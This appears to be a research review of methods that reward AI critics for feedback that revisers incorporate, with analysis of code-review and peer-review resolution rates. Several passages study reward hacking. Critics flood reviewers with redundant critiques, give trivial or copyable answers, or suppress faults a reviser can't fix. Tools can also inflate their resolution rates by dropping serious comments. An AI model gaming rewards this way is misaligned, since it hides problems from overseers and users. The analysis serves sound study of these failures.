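TAIScore doesn't entirely remove the incentive to make easy requests. A valid critique that is too difficult for the reviser will score low on uptake and targeted improvement, so the critic learns to avoid it. Kim and colleagues intend this, because they want feedback that a particular reviser can use. For an overseer, though, it could be a serious drawback, since the critic might stop reporting faults that the system can't fix. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether trained critics reported fewer of these faults.

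None of these experiments trained a critic on uptake alone, so they don't show whether such a critic would learn to give trivial feedback, as expected. But critics have learned to exploit other rewards. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for covering the points in human critiques learned to produce far too many critiques. With a different similarity measure, it eventually learned to repeat identical ones.

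Limiting the number of comments would prevent the first of these exploits. The critic in *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) may make only one or two suggestions and must base them on the task's official scoring. A single trivial suggestion would still fit within the limit, so basing suggestions on the scoring probably matters more. *ProCrit* (2026) rewards feedback only when the revision visibly improves, so a trivial suggestion would get no reward there either.

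### What the TAIScore experiments show

Kim and colleagues compared TAIScore with two simpler rewards. One used a judge's rating of the critique and ignored the revision. The other asked whether the revision was better than the initial response, without showing the judge the critique. They used each trained critic to produce revisions by Qwen3-8B, then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer those revisions to its own initial responses. The table gives results on WritingBench, first for the immediate revisions and then for the responses that Qwen3-8B wrote after training:

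| Source of the critiques | Gain from immediate revision | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 72.33 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 | 75.41 |
| Critic rewarded for good-looking critiques | +1.90 | 75.18 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | +2.78 | 75.96 |
| TAIScore, with alternating training | – | 76.72 |

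After training, TAIScore beat the outcome-only reward by only 0.33 points, and the outcome-only reward achieved 91% of TAIScore's improvement over the starting model. The standard deviations of around 0.1 come from generating three sets of responses with the same trained model, so they don't show how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

On another benchmark, HelloBench, TAIScore led the outcome-only critic by much more in one category of long-form writing (53.78 to 45.14). But the untrained gpt-oss-120B critic scored 50.93 in that category, so the outcome-only critic may have done unusually badly there.

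Even a reliable lead for TAIScore wouldn't show that checking uptake helped, because no experiment rewarded uptake alone or removed it from TAIScore while keeping the rest. The two rewards also differ in precision. The outcome-only judge could rate a revision only "better", "equal" or "worse", so if all four revisions beat the initial response, they got the same reward and the critic learned nothing from them. TAIScore's ten-point scale can still separate them. An outcome reward with ten levels might have closed some of the gap.

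TAIScore's lead was twice as large for the immediate revisions (0.67 points). It may have shrunk because of how Kim and colleagues chose the training pairs. A separate judge compared each revision with the initial response, without seeing the critique, and only revisions it preferred could enter the training data. This filter would remove many of the failures caused by a poor critic and make the critics look more alike. It also means that the reviser's own training did not depend on whether revisions followed the feedback. A revision that ignored the critique could be included, and one that corrected a fault could be left out if the judge overlooked the correction, as judges often did in the planted-error experiment.

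Alternating training produced the best score. In each of three rounds, Kim and colleagues trained the critic with the current reviser, then trained the reviser on new pairs. Adapting the critic probably helped, because critics trained with a different reviser were less useful to Qwen3-8B. It scored 75.96 with a critic trained with it, 75.08 with one trained with Qwen3-4B, and 74.62 with one trained with Llama 3.2 3B. But alternating training also gave the reviser more recent examples of its own writing, which might have helped with any critic. Kim and colleagues did not run alternating training with the outcome-only reward for comparison.

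The control with mismatched critiques gives stronger evidence that the feedback caused improvement. Kim and colleagues also tried a generic critique, which asked for better clarity and relevance regardless of the response. It added 1.01 points to the immediate revision's score, about as much as revising with no critique. So the content of the matching critiques mattered on average. These results don't validate the uptake score for individual revisions, because the benchmark measured quality, not whether the reviser did what the critic asked.

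Kim and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge to check whether the reward depended on one judge's peculiarities. It scored 800 revisions, four for each of 200 prompts. The two judges shared a top choice for 89.5% of prompts, counting any overlap between tied winners as a match. When both judges ranked one revision above another, they agreed on the order 77.9% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, that is a kappa of about 0.56, which is moderate. These figures measure agreement on the final score, not on uptake, and nobody compared either model's uptake scores with human judgements.

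People did compare finished responses to 50 prompts. Three annotators judged each pair without knowing which system had written which response, and the majority decided:

| Comparison | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAIScore vs starting model | 42 | 5 | 3 |
| TAIScore vs untrained gpt-oss-120B critic | 35 | 7 | 7 |
| Alternating training vs TAIScore alone | 36 | 8 | 5 |

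These preferences are clear, so the improvements aren't limited to automatic scores. But the annotators didn't compare TAIScore with the outcome-only reward, which is the most relevant comparison for deciding whether the incorporation check is worth adding.

### Critics rewarded only for results

Several other methods reward a critic for the result of the revision without measuring whether the revision incorporated the critique. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO). The reviser writes five revisions for each critique, and a judge compares each one with the initial response in both orders. A win for the revision counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the critique's reward is the average. If its revisions win seven of the ten comparisons and tie one, the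 critique gets a reward of 0.75. Averaging over five revisions makes the reward depend less on chance than it would with a single revision.

The score still includes whatever improvement the reviser would have made unaided. RCO's best critic scored 84.3 out of 100 in testing, where 50 means the revisions were no better than the initial responses. Revisions without a critique scored 72.6. So the reviser could achieve about two-thirds of the critic's apparent benefit, 22.6 of the 34.3 points above 50, without any feedback.

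RCO did better than training the same critic on a judge's preferences between critiques, which scored 72.9. How good a critique looks to human readers is also a poor guide to its effect. On question answering, annotators preferred the RCO critic's critiques to those of its untrained version by 42.5% to 22.5%, but they slightly preferred the revisions based on the untrained critic's critiques (42.5% to 37.5%). That comparison used only 40 responses, so the reversal could be due to chance.

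For computer code, a program can replace the judge. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CTRL, which rewards a critic when the revised code passes every test. On a set of competitive programming problems, the share solved rose from 7.88% to 11.76% after one revision and 16.24% after five. With an untrained critic, one revision raised the share only to 8.36%.

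Xie and colleagues also measured how much the code changed. The revised code was less similar to the original with the trained critic (average similarity 0.31) than when the model critiqued itself (0.48). The trained critic therefore led to larger changes, but they may not have been the changes it asked for. If the tests still fail, the critic gets no reward, whether its advice was wrong or the reviser ignored good advice. Checking whether the revision followed the advice could separate these two cases.

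CTRL also uses its critic to decide when to stop revising. Each critique ends with a verdict on whether the code is correct, and revision continues until the verdict is positive. The trained critic's macro-F1 on these verdicts was 0.69, so it made many mistakes. An incorporation check couldn't replace the verdict, because a reviser can address every comment and still leave a fault the critic missed. But the check could help decide whether to repeat the last comment or look for a new problem.

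Outcome rewards can also distort a critic's advice. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried three such rewards on mathematics problems. The first rewarded correct revisions, and the second rewarded the change in correctness. Both made the critic too cautious, and it encouraged the reviser to leave wrong answers alone. The third gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right one. This made the critic too aggressive, so the reviser corrected more wrong answers but also ruined more right ones. Under each reward, the critic got better at recognising one kind of initial answer, right or wrong, but worse at recognising the other.

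Their two-stage method first rewards the critic for correctly judging the initial answer. It then rewards the critic for correct revisions, with a smaller reward for continuing to judge initial answers correctly. With a 3-billion-parameter model on a standard mathematics benchmark, accuracy was 36.9% without a critic, 46.1% with a critic trained by CTRL's method and 48.6% with one trained by the two-stage method. The two-stage critic's accuracy at judging initial answers was 82.8%, compared with 69.3% under CTRL's method.

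*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) uses a similar approach for web pages. Running the page in a browser shows which requirements it fails, so the critic can be rewarded for diagnosing those failures as well as for repairs that work. The reward for diagnosis continues throughout training, so the reviser's improvements to the page can't make up for a wrong diagnosis by the critic.

Both methods test whether the feedback was right and whether the result was right, but not whether the reviser followed the feedback. That omission matters less when a program or an answer key can check the feedback and the result. It also matters less in Xi and colleagues' experiments because the reviser had already learned to follow critiques reasonably well and was not trained further.

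Outcome rewards can work well for tasks like these. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to advise an AI agent while it worked, and rewarded the critic based on whether the agent eventually succeeded. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, the agent succeeded 46.9% of the time with the trained critic, 23.3% with the same critic before training, and 21.6% without a critic. The researchers didn't measure whether the agent followed the advice.

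Polezhaev and colleagues also describe how critics could exploit such a reward. On a short task that needs no tools, the critic may learn to solve the problem itself and tell the reviser to copy the answer. An incorporation check does not prevent this, because a reviser that copies the answer has followed the feedback. TAIScore might also give this critique a high score, since it is valid, is easy to follow and improves the response. The prompt that Kim and colleagues gave their untrained critics forbids rewriting the response, but a critic could still include a short answer in an ordinary comment.

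### Training a model to need no feedback

Some training methods use feedback to improve a model's first response, so that the model needs no critic later. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a prompt, receives a critique from a larger model and revises its answer. One of the paper's two methods then trains the model to give the successful revision as its first answer, without seeing the critique.

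This method compares the revision's reward with the average reward for first answers. If two of eight first answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct revision receives a weight of +0.75 and a wrong one receives −0.25. Comparing revisions only with one another would give the model nothing to learn from when they were all correct, even if most of its first answers were still wrong. In the second method, the model learns to predict the critique of its answer, in addition to the usual training on rewards.

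Song and colleagues measured the accuracy of first answers after training, with no feedback available:

| Training method | Logic puzzles | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.8% | 37.6% |
| Rewards for first answers only | 37.3% | 52.6% |
| Rewards for first answers and revisions | 35.2% | 52.3% |
| Learning from successful revisions | 80.2% | 54.8% |
| Learning to predict critiques | 88.0% | 56.7% |

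Rewarding both attempts did no better than rewarding the first answer alone. Song and colleagues point out that a model can maximise this combined reward while ignoring the feedback. When the model learned from successful revisions, replacing the critique with a statement of whether the answer was right gave worse results, so the content of the feedback evidently helped. But the researchers didn't measure whether the model had used the critique, and they gave correct revisions the same weight either way.

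Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, also train a model on its first answers and revisions together, and score both by correctness. They gave an already trained model different kinds of feedback on questions it had failed in all four attempts. It solved 55% of them after step-by-step critiques, but 7% when told only that its answer was wrong. This again shows that detailed feedback can help, but not which revisions followed it.

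For these methods, a correct revision is a good training example even if it ignored the critique, so checking whether revisions followed the critique might discard useful data. But an overseer who wants to know whether a model accepts correction would have to test that separately, because better first answers don't show it. When a model makes fewer mistakes, the overseer also has fewer chances to see how it responds to correction.

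## Records of real revisions: code review and peer review

Software companies already run something close to an incorporation check on a large scale. A programmer who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request, and others comment on the change before anyone merges it into the main code. Several companies sell AI reviewers that write such comments, and they judge these tools partly by how often programmers fix what the comments point out. Each pull request preserves the initial version, the feedback and the revision, so a model can judge hundreds of thousands of pull requests. Peer review of scientific papers leaves similar records.

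### How tools decide that a comment was resolved

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tracks a "resolution rate" for its code reviewer, Bugbot. Bugbot reports possible bugs, and when the programmer merges the pull request, a language model checks which of them the final code has fixed. Kaplan writes in *Building a better Bugbot* that Cursor checked the model's verdicts with the programmers who wrote its own pull requests and found nearly all the verdicts correct, but gives no figures. The model checks only whether each bug is gone, not why, so the rate measures issue resolution. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes a similar measure.

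Uber reruns its AI code reviewer, uReview, five times on the final code and counts a comment as addressed if no run produces a similar one, according to ZenML's *AI-Powered Code Review System at Scale*. This works well if uReview reliably finds the same faults. If a fault remains and each run has an independent 50% chance of reporting it, all five runs will miss it 3% of the time, but if the chance is 20%, they will miss it 33% of the time. False alarms are a bigger problem, because a mistaken comment that uReview never repeats would count as addressed even if nobody changed the code. In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Uber reported that programmers addressed 67% of about 25,000 comments a week.

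Two research teams have compared their automated judges with human labels. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) used one model to decide whether a comment contained a specific suggestion, and another to decide whether later changes to the same file addressed all, some or none of it. On 150 comments labelled by hand, the two models together identified the addressed comments with 91.5% accuracy. This figure is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the best pair of models using the same 150 comments. The human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.67 to 0.76, depending on who or what had written the comments.

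All 150 comments concerned files that somebody later changed, but many of the changes were unrelated to the comments. Programmers addressed 80% of the human comments, 36% of those from AI tools that comment on particular lines, and 26% of those from AI tools that review whole files. A change to the file is therefore poor evidence that a reviser followed the feedback.

Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, checked whether programmers followed a code review tool's suggestions in over 500,000 pull requests. A small model, GPT-5 Nano, lists the tool's suggestions and the problems the programmer dealt with afterwards, then matches the two lists. Experts repeated the matching for 125 suggestions. They were unsure about 14 and agreed with the model on 95 of the other 111 (kappa 0.71). But they worked from the model's list of what the programmer had done, so this test couldn't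 reveal changes the model had missed. A different method, which compares each comment directly with the later changes, agreed with the main one on 82% of verdicts (kappa 0.63). Both kappas are higher than the 0.24 that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found for complaints from users of chat models, perhaps because code review comments are usually more specific.

### Why the published rates disagree

Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, gives Cursor's resolution rates for its own tool and five rivals. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Martian, the company that maintains their benchmark, cover the same six tools. Both sets of figures come from public code:

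| Tool | Cursor's figures | Martian's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Bugbot | 78.1% | 68.5% |
| Greptile | 63.5% | 72.8% |
| CodeRabbit | 49.0% | 55.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.7% | 60.9% |
| Codex | 45.1% | 67.4% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 30.9% | 65.1% |

Cursor's tool leads by 15 points in Cursor's own figures but ranks second to Greptile in Martian's. Neither source is fully independent, since one of Zhang's co-authors works at Greptile and another at Augment, whose tool is also in the benchmark.

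The largest gap, 34 points for Gemini, probably comes mostly from how the two analyses handle pull requests with no human activity after the tool's review. These make up more than half of the pull requests in Martian's data, and Zhang and colleagues leave them out because the programmer may never have read the comments. Counting each as zero would lower the average rate across tools from about 60% to below 30%. Cursor doesn't mention leaving any out in its post. The two analyses also average differently, since Martian's figures give every pull request equal weight however many comments it received.

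Sun and colleagues found much lower rates. Programmers addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of the comments from four AI tools, compared with 60.0% of human comments on the same projects. Those tools ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their rates are weak evidence about current tools. The study's method would also miss a fix made in a different file.

### What an unresolved comment means

The developers in Lin, Liang and colleagues' study of CodeRabbit rejected many valid comments as well as invalid ones. Zhao is therefore wrong to infer that because programmers had resolved 52% of the bugs Bugbot reported, the rest were false positives. A programmer may also accept a comment but fix the problem in a later pull request, and none of these measures would count that fix.

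Zhang and colleagues tested whether programmers' actions reflect the quality of the comments. Experts read 150 comments without seeing how the programmer had responded, and judged that 60.7% identified real problems. Tools whose comments identified real problems more often also tended to have higher resolution rates, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools. This supports using resolution rates for rough comparisons between tools, although some tools contributed only six or seven comments. It doesn't show whether any particular ignored comment was wrong.

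If about 40% of comments are mistaken, a programmer who makes every justified fix and refuses every mistaken one will have a resolution rate of about 60%. Another programmer could get the same rate by following a random 60% of comments. To tell them apart, an overseer also needs to know which comments were right.

### What a resolved comment means

A programmer may fix a bug for reasons unrelated to the tool's comment, such as having already noticed it or having heard about it from a human reviewer. None of these code review studies measured how often this happens. A company could measure it by having its tool write comments on a random share of pull requests without posting them, then counting how many of those comments the final code resolves anyway.

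A fix may also be incomplete or temporary. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative numbers. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and the code then goes through four revisions:

1. The programmer reformats the line without changing what it does.
2. The function rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero.
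3. A new helper function rejects both, which resolves the comment.
4. Someone changes the helper, and the main function accepts zero again.

A system that only checks whether the commented line changed will mark the problem as resolved at the first step. A test based on the reviewer's example will pass from the second step onwards. Only the third version is correct, so a judgment that the comment is resolved applies to one version of the code and may not hold for later ones.

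Alenezi measured these errors in 441 artificial revision histories. Treating a changed line as a fix gave the wrong answer for 72.9% of the versions in which the fault remained. That figure depends largely on the mix of histories, so it isn't an estimate for real projects. Running one test based on the reviewer's example reduced the error rate to 37%, and running three tests reduced it to 11%. Stopping after the first pass missed every fault that came back. Rerunning the three tests whenever the code they depended on changed caught 80% of the returning faults. This gave the same verdicts as rerunning them after every revision, with about a third fewer test runs.

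Some errors came from the comments. A second set of tests, written using only the comments and the original code, gave different results from the first set on 7% of versions, mostly where the comment was unclear about the requirement.

### A randomised trial with peer reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) is the one large randomised study among these records. It took place at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference, and the revisers were the reviewers. After a reviewer submitted a report on a paper, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could suggest improvements, such as making a vague criticism more specific. The reviewer could ignore the suggestions, and the paper's authors never saw them.

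The researchers randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the system gave no feedback on some of the selected reviews, mainly those that were already good. Even if reviewers had updated none of those, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, still 13 points above the control group, so the feedback clearly caused many of the updates.

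Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the original and updated reviews to find out which suggestions the reviewers had taken up. It counted 12,222 suggestions as incorporated, about two-thirds of those given to reviewers who updated their reviews and just under 18% of all suggestions.

Thakkar and colleagues checked this judge on 222 suggestions they had labelled by hand, and report an accuracy of 92%, a false positive rate of 5.9% and a false negative rate of 0.9%. Both error rates are shares of all 222 suggestions, so the 5.9% understates how lenient the judge was. It wrongly passed 13 of the 90 suggestions labelled as not taken up, or 14%, and missed 2 of the 132 labelled as taken up. Agreement is still very good, with a kappa of about 0.86. Correcting for these errors would lower the total from 12,222 to about 11,400.

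The researchers then rechecked the 15 disagreements and decided that the judge had been right in 10 of them. Some of those corrections are probably fair, but rechecking the disagreements alone can only raise the judge's score, because it misses any mistakes the judge shared with the labellers.

One of the paper's examples shows how little a reviewer may need to do to pass. The reviewer had complained that a method was applied only to classifying images. The feedback suggested asking how the method might be adapted to other tasks, and offered two sample questions. The reviewer left the complaint as it was and pasted in both questions word for word. This is a reasonable success because it made the review more useful to the authors, but such copying could also earn an easy reward in training. The judge was told to fail any suggestion if the reviewer's original comment was still there verbatim.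 Applied strictly, that rule would exclude this example and every other improvement made only by adding text.

The randomisation shows that feedback caused updates, but not how many of the 12,222 suggestions reviewers would have carried out without the feedback. The judge ran only on reviews that had received feedback. Generating suggestions for the control reviews without sending them, then running the same judge, would have given a baseline for each kind of suggestion.

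Some evidence suggests that the updates improved the reviews. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and updated reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. They saw only reviews whose authors had taken up more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result doesn't show whether higher uptake goes with greater improvement.

### Matching comments to edits

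In peer review, authors revise their paper after reading the reviewers' comments. In *ARIES*, D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues (2023) tried to find the edits that each comment led to. An expert went through 196 comments with both versions of the paper and the authors' replies. A second annotator agreed well with the expert on a sample of 25 (kappa 0.8).

| How the authors dealt with the comment | Share of comments |
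|---|---|
| Edited the text of the paper | 43% |
| Changed the paper in a way the extracted text didn't show, such as a new figure | 7% |
| Answered only in their reply to the reviewer | 28% |
| Did not address it | 22% |

A judge that compared only the text of the two versions would find no response to 57% of the comments, although the authors had responded to most of those in some other way. Some of the replies probably explained why the reviewer was mistaken. To recognise a justified refusal, an overseer therefore needs to see the reviser's explanation as well as the revision.

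Matching comments to edits was hard even for people when they lacked the replies. An expert who saw only the comment and the changes to the text had an F1 score of 70.7 out of 100, while GPT-4 scored 27.0. The GPT-4 result is now mainly of historical interest, but the human score remains useful because it suggests that the two versions of a paper often don't contain enough information to connect an edit with a comment.

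Authors' replies to reviewers can link comments to edits. D'Arcy and colleagues looked for replies that quoted a reviewer's comment and then used much the same wording as an edit to the paper. Of 50 matches, 46 were correct, but this method found only 2% of the matches in the hand-labelled set. The method can be used to collect training examples from a large archive, but not to measure how often authors follow feedback.

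When D'Arcy and colleagues had GPT-4 write the edits, it often paraphrased the comment instead of working the change into the paper. It almost never wrote an edit suggesting that the reviewer was wrong, though real authors sometimes did.

### Separating agreement from action

Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *GOODPOINT*, use authors' replies to train a critic. Their data cover about 19,000 ICLR papers. GPT-4.1 splits each discussion into separate pieces of feedback and gives each one two labels, one for whether the authors agreed with the point and one for what they said they would do about it. Suppose a reviewer complains that a paper tests its method on only one dataset. The authors might reply in any of these ways:

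| | Authors promise to act | Authors promise nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Authors agree** | "We will add a second dataset." | "True, but our main result is a proof." |
| **Authors disagree** | "One is enough, and we will explain why." | "We tested on three." |

Only feedback in the top left cell counts as successful. Separate labels are useful because an incorporation check alone can't distinguish a valid comment that the authors chose not to act on from a mistaken one. But the action label records promises rather than edits, including promises to leave the matter for future work. Authors have a reason to sound agreeable when replying to reviewers, who help decide whether the conference accepts the paper. Mun and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using actual revisions in future.

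Mun and colleagues' validation of their labels is weaker than it first appears. They report accuracies of 93.6% for agreement and 94.1% for action. Two members of the team also labelled 111 pieces of feedback, and gave the same answer on 87.4% of them for agreement and 91.9% for action. But Cohen's kappa was 0.000 for agreement and 0.271 for action. A kappa of zero most likely means that one annotator gave every item the same label. The team prefers a different statistic, which assumes that chance agreement is always 50% and gives 0.75 and 0.84. They are right that kappa can understate agreement when one answer is very common. However, the rare cases here are those where authors rejected the feedback, and these figures provide almost no evidence that people can identify them consistently.

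The labels still seem useful for training. Mun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B first on successful feedback, then to prefer valid feedback to invalid feedback and the original wording to deliberately worsened versions. A second model predicted how authors would respond, and after filtering for quality, the predicted success rate rose from 8.0% to 14.7%. That predictor was unreliable, partly because it had trained on equal numbers of both answers. Its accuracy on agreement was 71.7% in a test set where authors had agreed 86.4% of the time.

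A small study with 13 authors is more convincing. Each assessed feedback on their own paper without being told which model had written it:

| Critic | Authors agreed | Authors would act | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 41.5% | 32.3% | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 58.1% | 40.3% | 2.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.3% | 56.9% | 3.40 |

The trained critic's gains in helpfulness and specificity were statistically significant, but its gains in agreement and action were not. For every critic, authors agreed with more feedback than they were willing to act on.

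### When the resolution rate becomes the target

Cursor uses the resolution rate to decide which changes to make to Bugbot. Kaplan reports that 40 major experiments raised the rate from 52% to over 70%. A tool can raise its rate by dropping the comments that programmers are least likely to act on, even if those comments matter most. For example, if a tool makes equal numbers of trivial and serious comments, and programmers resolve 90% of the trivial ones and 50% of the serious ones, its rate is 70%. Dropping the serious comments would raise it to 90%.

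Over the same period, the average number of bugs Bugbot reported per run rose from 0.4 to 0.7, so programmers fixed more of its reported bugs in total. Kaplan doesn't say whether the bugs became more or less serious. Cursor also tests Bugbot on code in which people have marked the bugs, which should reveal whether it has stopped looking for the difficult ones.

Sun and colleagues measured which comments programmers address more often. For AI comments with a specific suggestion, the rate was 23.2% when more than about half of the comment was code, and 4.2% when it contained none. Ready-made code is easy to paste in, although comments with more code may contain better suggestions. The least experienced contributors to a project addressed 16.1% of such comments, and the most experienced 3.3%. A company could therefore raise its tool's rate just by finding less experienced users.

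Comments that are easy to resolve aren't always trivial, however. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* gives resolution rates of 36–43% for comments on readability, bugs and maintainability, and says that programmers resolve fewer comments on design, which often call for broader changes. Bugs aren't trivial, so whether programmers resolve a comment seems to depend more on the size of the change than on the importance of the problem. Zhang and colleagues also found that programmers dismissed minor comments inconsistently. None of these sources measured whether a tool tuned to raise its resolution rate starts to make more trivial comments.

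Records of which comments programmers acted on can also be used to train a critic. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer comments that programmers had acted on. It scored 6 to 9 points higher on F1 than the same model trained with the labels reversed, and 3.3 points higher than the untrained model in the better of two set-ups. The labels evidently contain useful information, but the model may be learning which comments programmers find easy to act on as well as which are correct.

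Bugbot now also learns from individual projects. Zhao describes how it creates rules for later reviews from downvotes, developers' replies and problems that only human reviewers caught. Learning from the problems it missed should push it to report more, which a resolution rate alone would not do. But a team that habitually dismisses security warnings could teach it to stop giving them.

The rate will become harder to interpret as AI agents do more of the revising. Cursor now offers agents that write fixes for the bugs Bugbot reports, and users merge over 35% of the proposed changes. The rate still partly reflects human judgement when a person has to approve each fix. If an agent carried out every comment and merged the result, even a reviewer whose comments were mostly wrong would have a rate near 100%.
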